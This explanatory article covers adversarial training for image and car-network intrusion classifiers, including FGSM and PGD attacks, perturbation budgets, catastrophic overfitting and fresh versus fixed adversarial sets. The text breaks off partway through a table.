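# Adversarial training with attacks generated per batch and a rising perturbation budget

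## Evasion attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. The developer trains the model on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause mistakes, each paired with its correct label, so that the model still gives the right answer when someone alters an input in a similar way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as the most widely studied family of defences of its kind. In one of its many versions, which Marchiori and Conti (2024) named "adaptive online adversarial training" in *CANEDERLI*, the attack algorithm computes new alterations for every small batch of training inputs, and the permitted size of the alterations grows during training.

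### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. The input, such as an image or a network packet, is represented as a list of numbers. For an image, each number is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. A neural-network classifier turns the list into one score per category. A last step called softmax rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which lets users treat them as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The category with the highest score is the label. The internal numbers that training adjusts are called the network's parameters.

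To adjust the model's parameters, the training program measures error with a loss, a single number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters lists how much the loss would rise or fall for a small increase in each parameter, and training moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

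An attacker can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and the attacker shifts each pixel in the direction that raises it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the simplest attack of this sort, which moves every pixel by the same small amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

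Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why changes too small to see can have a large effect on a classifier. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Moving all of them by 3 per cent of their range shifts the score by about 92 average weights, whereas switching one input from fully off to fully on shifts it by about one. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but their designers make them behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this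 near-linearity makes them vulnerable to small changes.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack interferes with the training itself, often by adding altered or mislabelled examples to the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use this difference in timing to classify attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

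In the best-known evasion attack on an image, Goodfellow and colleagues caused the classifier GoogLeNet to change its label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". They altered each value in the photograph by no more than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a viewer would not notice the difference. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

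*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio et al., 2025) studies the controller area network, the internal network over which a car's electronic units exchange messages. The network has no authentication, so an attacker who controls one unit can inject forged sensor readings or commands. Manufacturers can add a detector to catch these forgeries. The evasion attack adjusts the forged packets until the detector classifies them as normal. The adjusted packets must still do their damage, a condition with no real counterpart in the panda picture.

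Poisoning attacks, unlike evasion attacks, manipulate the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the trained classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. In 2006, researchers fed fake suspicious traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms, which misled it about what worms look like. Adversarial training also adds manipulated inputs to the training data, but the defender adds them and keeps the correct labels.

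### The perturbation budget

Researchers limit how much an attack may change an input. Without a limit, the attack could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, and its success would not reveal a flaw in the model. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The change is written δ (delta) and is a list of numbers added to the input. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of such a list.

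The two most common norms for measuring the perturbation δ are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity budget caps each change separately and lets the attacker change any number of values. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

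Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, which makes one level equal to 1/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight levels, so a red value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Some papers skip the division and count in levels, including *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which writes the same budget for CIFAR-10 as ε = 8.

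*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defended image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the ranking uses a budget of 8/255 (eight intensity levels) for L-infinity attacks and 0.5 for L2 attacks. The two budgets are not on the same scale. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of little more than two levels in each of an image's 3,072 values, or a change of half the range in a single value. An attack that changes every value by eight levels has an L2 size of about 1.74.

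The perturbation budget, ε, is meant to be small enough that the true label never changes. Mądry and colleagues point out that on the 0-to-1 scale, an L-infinity budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover. Even a sensible ε covers only some of what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. In network traffic, packets must also obey the rules of their protocol, and methods carried over from images tend to produce packets that could not exist. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small bounded alterations necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

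### What the attacker can access

The damage an attack does also depends on what the attacker knows. White-box access means full access to the model and its data, and black-box access means none. Grey-box access is anything in between, though the exact boundaries differ between studies.

| Access | Vassilev and colleagues | Longari and colleagues | Marchiori and Conti |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full knowledge of the system | Model and training data | Model and vehicle data |
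| Grey-box | Partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters | Training data, not the model | Either the data or the model |
| Black-box | Little or no knowledge, but the attacker may query the model | Neither; the attacker has data from a similar vehicle | Neither |

The grey-box results from the two car studies are thus hard to compare. An attacker who has the model can compute its exact gradients, while one who has only the data must train a substitute and hope that attacks on it also work on the target. They often do, which researchers call transfer. The source model is the one whose gradients produce an attack, whether or not it is also the target.

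The choice of source model can matter more than the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3 per cent on unaltered images. A seven-step gradient attack computed on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0 per cent. The same attack left accuracy at 64.2 per cent when computed on a separately trained copy, and at 86.0 per cent when computed on a copy trained only on unaltered images. Longari and colleagues found a similar but less consistent ordering in cars. White-box attacks degraded detectors by up to 60 per cent, against 39 per cent for grey-box and 43 per cent for black-box attacks, and some alterations made without access to the model made the packets easier to detect.

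### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. Croce and colleagues define it ideally as the share labelled correctly for every permitted δ, but computing that exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find errors that theirs missed. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1 per cent against a one-step attack, 50.0 per cent against seven steps and 45.8 per cent against twenty, all at ε = 8. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its attack and ε.

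Results have since improved considerably. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 reaches 75.28 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is 93.6 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. Part of the gap in clean accuracy is due to different network designs, but when Bunzel matched each robust model to an ordinary one of the same or a related design, the robust models still trailed by 7.6 percentage points on average.

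Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies once they are attacked. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 54.2 per cent of images under the twenty-step attack and 12.7 per cent without an attack. If the images it already misclassified stayed wrong, the attack caused errors on a further 41.5 per cent of images, out of the 87.3 per cent it had classified correctly. That is a success rate of about 47.5 per cent, lower than the 54.2 per cent error rate.

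Intrusion detectors need another measure, because accuracy can flatter them. On traffic with one malicious packet in a hundred, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99 per cent accurate and useless. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector with perfect precision that catches only a tenth of attacks scores 0.18, and a detector that flags nothing scores 0.

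### Training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial training by giving half the weight in the loss to clean inputs and half to inputs altered by their own one-step attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues later stated the aim as a single optimisation problem, with no separate term for clean inputs:

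min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Training chooses the model parameters theta to minimise the expected value of the largest loss that any perturbation delta of size at most epsilon can cause.

- θ, "theta", stands for the parameters of the model f.
- E, "the expected value", is the average over pairs of an input x and its correct label y, drawn from the data the model will meet.
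- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, "the norm of delta is at most epsilon", restricts the alteration to the budget.
- L( f(x + δ), y ), "the loss of f of x plus delta, against y", is the error on the altered input, judged by the original label.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by looking for the permitted alteration that most increases the model's loss, and the defender then trains the model to minimise that loss. If the largest loss within the budget is small, no permitted alteration can fool the model, so the formulation appeals to people who want a guarantee. However, the maximum is hard to find for a neural network. Attack algorithms only approximate it, and a model trained against a poor approximation may be robust to few other attacks.

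The usual procedure finds a perturbation δ that raises the loss, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the altered input. Danskin's theorem justifies that step when the loss is smooth and δ truly maximises it. Neither condition holds for typical networks. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in their experiments, so the case for the procedure is largely empirical.

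A batch is the small group of training examples used to compute one gradient and make one update to θ, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so batches of 128 give 391 updates per epoch. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, for instance by training a classifier on altered inputs after it works well on clean ones.

A developer who trains a model on the min-max problem must choose which model to compute the attacks against, how often to renew them, and whether to vary ε. In the formula, the attacks are computed against the model in training, but a developer can also use attacks computed against another source model. Every update changes θ and may change the worst δ, which is a reason to compute fresh attacks against the current parameters, though computing a fixed adversarial set once and reusing it takes much less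 computation. The formula has a constant ε, but a budget schedule can raise it gradually over the whole run, or from near zero to its maximum within each epoch. The model then spends much of its training on an easier problem than the one it is tested on.

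## Generating attacks for each training batch

At each training step, a program that generates new attacks for every batch draws a set of labeled inputs. It holds the model's parameters θ fixed while it searches for a damaging alteration δ to each input. It then runs the altered inputs through the model, often along with the clean ones, computes the loss and updates θ once. It discards the alterations after the update and searches for a new δ when the same input returns in the next epoch. Goodfellow and colleagues already used this method in 2014, so that their examples would "resist the current version of the model".

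```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y) of the training set:
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:                     # θ does not change here
            g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to x
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to [−ε, ε] and x + δ to the valid pixel range
        loss ← (1 − w) · L(f(x), y) + w · L(f(x + δ), y)
        θ ← θ − η · (gradient of loss with respect to θ)
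        discard δ
```

Here K is the number of attack steps, α is the size of each step, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far θ moves. The weight w is the share of the loss that comes from attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used w = 0.5, and Mądry and colleagues used w = 1. A developer who uses a fixed adversarial set moves the search for δ out of the loop.

### The single-step attack

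For a small alteration, the loss at the altered input is roughly the loss at the clean input plus a sum with one term per input value:

L( f(x + δ), y ) ≈ L( f(x), y ) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each gᵢ is the gradient's entry for the input value xᵢ. The attacker cannot change the clean loss, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. An L-infinity budget caps every δᵢ separately, and the attacker can therefore maximise each term without regard to the others, by choosing +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

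δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under the approximation, it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With an L2 budget, the best step is along the gradient itself, δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

A classifier with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Its weights are (2, −1), its bias is zero, and it gives the positive label when the score is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.5) has a positive label and a score of 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. For a score s, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the attacker raises the loss by lowering the score. That means reducing the first input, whose weight is positive, and increasing the second, whose weight is negative. The score after a shift of ε is

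2(0.6 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.7 − 3ε

| ε | Attacked input | Score | Loss | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.40 | Positive |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.64 | Positive |
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.80 | Negative |

The label flips once ε passes 0.7/3, or about 0.233. No other change within the budget does more damage, because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so the linear approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

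Suppose the training program now takes one step on the attacked input (0.3, 0.8), with a learning rate of 1 and the bias held at zero. The classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.55 there, so gradient descent adds 0.55 × (0.3, 0.8) to the weights, which become roughly (2.16, −0.56). The clean score rises to 1.02, and the score under the worst attack with ε = 0.3 rises from −0.2 to 0.2, so the attack now fails. A step on the clean input would have produced weights of about (2.20, −0.83) and a worst-case score of −0.01, so the attack would still have succeeded. The two steps increase the first weight about equally, but training on the attacked input moves the second weight much closer to zero, which reduces how far an attack can lower the score.

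### Several steps and a projection

FGSM uses the gradient at the clean input for the whole distance ε. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that raises the loss at first may later lower it. Kurakin and colleagues used the basic iterative method (BIM), which moves every pixel by one intensity level, recomputes the gradient and repeats. After each step, BIM clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8.

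Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, has the same update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ) )

Here gᵗ is the gradient at the current point xᵗ, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value. If a red value began at 100 and is now 107, a step of 2 takes it to 109, and with ε = 8 the projection brings it back to 108. Usage varies, but *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes PGD from iterated FGSM by its random starting point and restarts.

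The step size has to suit the number of steps. If K × α is smaller than ε, an attack that starts from the clean input cannot use its whole budget. If α is close to 2ε, the attack jumps from one edge of the permitted range to the other. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8, so a pixel could move 14 levels in total. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3.

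A random start gives the model a different attack on the same picture in each epoch. It also lets researchers check how much the result depends on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and compared the final losses. The runs ended far apart, but their losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. They concluded that one run usually does about as well as many, and they did not restart the attack within a training batch. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot exclude an isolated alteration with a much higher loss, but it suggests that an attacker who uses gradients would struggle to find one.

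### Why the update may use the attacked input

The update treats δ as a constant. Yet the worst δ depends on θ, so one might expect the correct gradient to include a further term for how the attack would respond to new parameters. The linear classifier shows why it does not. Its worst-case score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − ε( |w₁| + |w₂| )

Differentiating with respect to the weights gives x − ε · sign(w). For the example with ε = 0.3, this is (0.6 − 0.3, 0.5 + 0.3) = (0.3, 0.8), which is the attacked input. Holding the attacked input fixed and differentiating its score gives the same gradient.

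Danskin's theorem extends this result to a wider class of functions. At the worst δ, either the loss is flat with respect to small changes in δ or the budget prevents any change that would raise it. When θ changes slightly, the resulting change in the worst δ therefore has no first-order effect on the loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives a formal version, which requires the loss to be convex and differentiable in θ and the set of permitted δ to be closed and bounded.

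When several alterations tie for the worst, the theorem as stated in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a set of gradients, made up of the gradient at each tied alteration and every weighted average of them. A training program normally finds one alteration and uses only its gradient, which can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two alterations of the same picture produce equal losses, and that near the current parameters a and b these losses change as 2a + b and b − a. A gradient step to reduce the first loss lowers a by two units for every unit it lowers b. The first loss then falls by five units and the second rises by one, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

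Latorre et al. (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample of this kind to Mądry and colleagues' corollary to the theorem. They showed that a training step using the gradient at an optimal attack can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since making a model less sensitive to one alteration may make it more sensitive to others. Latorre et al. proposed a method that approximates the steepest safe direction from several attacks on each input. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks with the usual components, and Latorre et al. wrote that current theory could not explain why.

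An approximate attack causes a different problem. If the attack doesn't reach the maximum loss, training lowers only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the model has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding the model's errors, and the training loss doesn't show which. The second is most likely with single-step attacks. Still, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that training with PGD seems to work in practice, at least against the type of alteration used in training.

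### Mixed batches and random budgets

Kurakin and colleagues ran into several of these difficulties in 2016, when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They replaced half of each batch with attacked versions and kept the rest clean, using the loss

Loss = [ Σ L(clean inputs) + λ · Σ L(attacked inputs) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

where m is the batch size, k is the number of attacked inputs and λ is the weight of each attacked input relative to a clean one. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the attacked half contributed 4.8 of a total weight of 20.8, or about 23 per cent.

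They mixed the batches because of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread over the current batch. They found that batch normalisation worked well at this scale only if clean and attacked inputs shared a batch. Earlier researchers had replaced entire batches with attacked inputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy on clean inputs, but on ImageNet the mixture worked better.

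Kurakin and colleagues also drew ε at random for each training example, from a normal distribution centred on zero and truncated to values between 0 and 16. They observed that networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. Random budgets address this weakness, as a budget schedule might, but they follow no set order over time.

The method lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent, and raised accuracy under a one-step attack with ε = 8 from 27.2 to 74.5 per cent. Under an iterated version of that attack, however, the trained network scored only 3.0 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks, but this did not improve robustness, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on smaller images the following year.

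In the ImageNet experiments, networks trained on FGSM-altered images classified such images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its alterations are so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from them. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. To avoid it, they trained with an attack that does not use the correct label and instead pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

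### The cost of fresh attacks

A forward pass computes the model's output from its input, and a backward pass computes the gradients of the loss. Ordinary training needs one of each per update. An attack with K steps adds K of each, for a total of K + 1. Ten-step PGD therefore needs 11 of each per update, so a CIFAR-10 epoch of 391 updates takes 4,301 of each instead of 391. If the loss covers a clean copy of every input as well as an attacked one, the final forward and backward passes also process twice as many inputs.

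*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out that adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in its search for attacks. The paper proposes replacing the search with a penalty on the model's response along a few sensitive directions, which it derives from the network's internal activations without input gradients. Most other attempts to save computation shorten the search instead. FGSM training, for example, needs only two forward and two backward passes per update.

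Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the gradients for the parameters and the input in the same backward pass and uses them to update θ and δ together. PGD training uses only the input gradient during the attack. Free adversarial training repeats this joint update m times on each batch, then carries δ over to the next batch as a starting point, because some perturbations work on many different images. The attack is always slightly out of date because the program computes each change to δ just before it changes θ.

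*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compared Free adversarial training with 14 other methods. It used eight replays over 10 epochs, or 80 forward and backward passes per image. A 30-epoch run takes 330 passes per image with ten-step PGD and 60 with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, Free adversarial training reached 42.2 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.5 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 46.2 and 79.4 per cent for ten-step PGD training.

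Other methods reuse alterations from earlier epochs. ATTA, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2020, stores the δ for each image and starts from it in the next epoch. A few steps per epoch can then add up to a strong attack, provided that alterations that fooled the last epoch's model still work on the current one. New gradient steps in each epoch adapt the attack to the current model, unlike an attack from a fixed adversarial set. A related method, FGSM-MEP, also starts from alterations saved in earlier epochs. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), Gui, Jiang and colleagues credit it with avoiding the collapse that often ruins single-step training. Storing alterations can take a lot of memory, however. ATAS, an extension of ATTA, needs memory that grows with the dataset, and Teymourian and colleagues could not fit it on their graphics card for 100,000 training images.

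### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail abruptly. The model's accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and its clean accuracy hardly changes. A developer who monitors only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would miss the failure. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs by Teymourian and colleagues, FGSM-trained networks averaged 85.2 per cent on clean images, 86.0 per cent under FGSM and 0.06 per cent under ten-step PGD.

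Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM at several budgets. Its accuracy was 91.3 per cent at 5/255 but only 38.2 per cent at the smaller budget of 3/255. Along the attack's direction, the loss rises to a peak and then falls. A single large step passes over the peak, but PGD's small steps reach it. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. Training with steps of one fixed size corrects the model where the steps land but leaves it undefended between there and the original input.

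After the collapse, the attack can help the model. Gui and colleagues followed a CIFAR-10 run that collapsed at epoch 91, and found that FGSM then moved most of the misclassified training images to their correct labels, so the inner maximisation was no longer maximising the loss.

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, with the FGSM pattern as the trigger, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the model's weights. Liu and colleagues study a separate, slower decline in robust accuracy on test data, which occurs late in multi-step training as the model fits the hardest training examples. Stopping training early helps with this decline.

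Several remedies for catastrophic overfitting make the single step less predictable. In 2020, Wong and colleagues introduced FGSM-RS, which adds uniform noise of up to ε before the FGSM step. N-FGSM, from 2022, doubles the noise and does not clip the final alteration to the budget, so a pixel may move by up to 3ε during training. GradAlign instead penalizes differences in direction between the loss gradients at the clean input and at a randomly shifted input, which discourages bumps in the loss surface. A developer can also watch for catastrophic overfitting and switch to PGD when it begins.

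### An adaptive step size

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues proposed, estimates how far the attack can step before it passes the top of the bump. The program already has the slope of the loss at the start of the step, and the backward pass for the update can supply the slope at the end. Call the ratio of the end slope to the starting slope r. If the loss follows a parabola along the attack's direction, a step of size α that produced the ratio r implies a peak at

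α* = α / (1 − r)

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, r is 0.5 and the peak is twice the step's length from the starting point. If the slope at the end is equal and opposite to the slope at the start, r is −1 and the step has passed the peak, which was at its halfway point. When r is 1 or more, the parabola has no peak ahead, and SORA uses its largest permitted step, 2ε.

In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, smooths r over many batches and applies the result to the next batch, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. It also draws a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*. Like N-FGSM, it adds random noise and does not clip the total perturbation to ε.

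The direction of the gradient also gives early warning. In one FGSM run, the gradients at the start and end of the step began to diverge at around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

The next table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, under AutoAttack at 8/255. PathMNIST contains small images of colorectal tissue, and the wide network is larger than the standard one.

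| Training method | Backward passes per update | CIFAR-10, standard network | CIFAR-10, wide network | PathMNIST, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GradAlign | 2 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 0.8 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 1.9 |
| SORA | 2 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 40.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 50.7 |

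A remedy that works in one setting may fail completely in another. Random noise worked for the standard network on CIFAR-10 but not for the wide one, and N-FGSM, which did well on both networks, failed on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used each method's recommended settings in these comparisons. When they tuned N-FGSM for PathMNIST, its accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 18.8 to 37.1 per cent, but the same settings reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7 to 39.8 per cent.

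SORA's adaptive step matters mainly on the harder data. On CIFAR-10, the step size was almost always the largest permitted, which helps explain why SORA's results barely differ from N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent.

Teymourian and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models at four values of ε. Each cell below gives the percentage clean accuracy, then the percentage robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

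| Training method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 48.2 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

MultiGrad runs the attack from several random starts and changes only the pixels where the gradients from those starts agree. The figure for its robust accuracy at 8/255 comes from the main CIFAR-10 results in *SORA*, because the comparison across budgets lists 43.3, which is the same as its AutoAttack score.

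Larger budgets make catastrophic overfitting more likely. MultiGrad's robust accuracy falls from 36.7 per cent at 12/255 to zero at 16/255. N-FGSM and SORA avoid this collapse, but both lose clean accuracy as the budget grows, and SORA loses 20 points between the smallest budget and the largest. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

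Teymourian and colleagues describe SORA as the only fast method that matches or beats its best rival in every setting. Their own results include an exception on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With the wide network, SORA scored 14.3 per cent under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 16.6, though SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. Multi-step attacks are still hard to replace. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD beat SORA by five points with one extra forward and backward pass per update, and ten-step PGD beat it by 15.

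## Fresh attacks compared with a fixed adversarial set

To build a fixed adversarial set, a developer usually starts with a finished classifier, whose parameters are θ₀. The developer attacks it once on every training input xᵢ, stores the altered copies with their correct labels, and trains the classifier further on them:

δᵢ = Attack(θ₀, xᵢ, ε), once per input

With fresh attacks, the training program runs the same search against θₜ, the parameters at update t, each time the input appears in a batch:

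δᵢ = Attack(θₜ, xᵢ, ε), once per input in every epoch

In principle, the two procedures differ only in which model parameters the attacks are generated against. The comparison in the paper that introduced adaptive online adversarial training also changed three other things.

### Four changes at once

Marchiori and Conti fine-tuned already trained intrusion detectors on adversarial samples. In the instructions for their code, *On The Impact of Adversarial Training and Transferability* (2024), the user generates the attacks and saves them as files before adversarial training begins. Their adaptive method trains on the legitimate inputs in each batch, generates every type of attack on that batch, trains on the results, and raises the perturbation budget ε as training proceeds. The fine-tuned detectors resisted attacks but lost much of their accuracy on ordinary traffic. The adaptive method avoided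 this loss.

| What changed | Fine-tuning on a fixed set | Adaptive online training | Result it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | The finished model | The current model | Robustness to new attacks on the trained model |
| Clean data in training | None mentioned | In every batch | Clean accuracy |
| Starting point | A finished model | Apparently a new model | Robustness to large alterations |
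| ε | Constant | Rising | Both accuracies, through the difficulty of the task |

Four either-or choices allow 16 combinations, and the car study tested two. Other researchers have varied some of the choices separately.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the share of clean images in their ImageNet training and used fresh attacks throughout. With 4 of the 32 images in a batch attacked, accuracy was 78.3 per cent on clean images and 69.4 per cent under a one-step attack at ε = 8. With 16 attacked, the figures were 77.6 and 76.1 per cent, and with all 32 attacked they were 76.3 and 75.9 per cent. Removing the last 16 clean images therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points without improving robustness, even though the attacks were fresh. An experiment on reading comprehension, described below, kept the clean data alongside a fixed adversarial set and lost almost no accuracy on clean inputs. Models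 therefore forget clean data because it is left out of training, whether the attacks are fresh or fixed.

How much a model forgets also depends on how far the attacked inputs are from clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random, most often near zero, so even batches in which every image was attacked contained many nearly clean images. A model fine-tuned only on heavily altered inputs may get no training examples that resemble ordinary data.

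The timing of the first attacks seems to matter less. Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of about 150,000 updates, then added fresh attacks. Final clean accuracy varied by no more than 0.2 points, but longer delays reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points. A network is still only partly trained after 40,000 updates, but the experiment gives no reason to think a late start makes clean accuracy collapse.

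The size of the alterations can also determine whether fine-tuning improves robustness. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. Fine-tuning on its output for one extra epoch made image classifiers markedly more robust. Fine-tuning on magnified versions of the same alterations reduced robustness, and fine-tuning on FGSM images could also reduce it. If a fixed adversarial set gives poor results, the reason may therefore be that its alterations are too large, rather than that they were generated against an earlier version of the model.

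### A frozen attack on the linear classifier

The two-input classifier from the previous section shows what a frozen attack can miss. The clean input (0.6, 0.5) has a positive label. With ε = 0.3, the attack on the weights (2, −1) produced the copy (0.3, 0.8). Suppose the developer stores that copy, and later training changes the weights to (−1, 2).

| Input | Score with weights (−1, 2) | Predicted label |
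|---|---|---|
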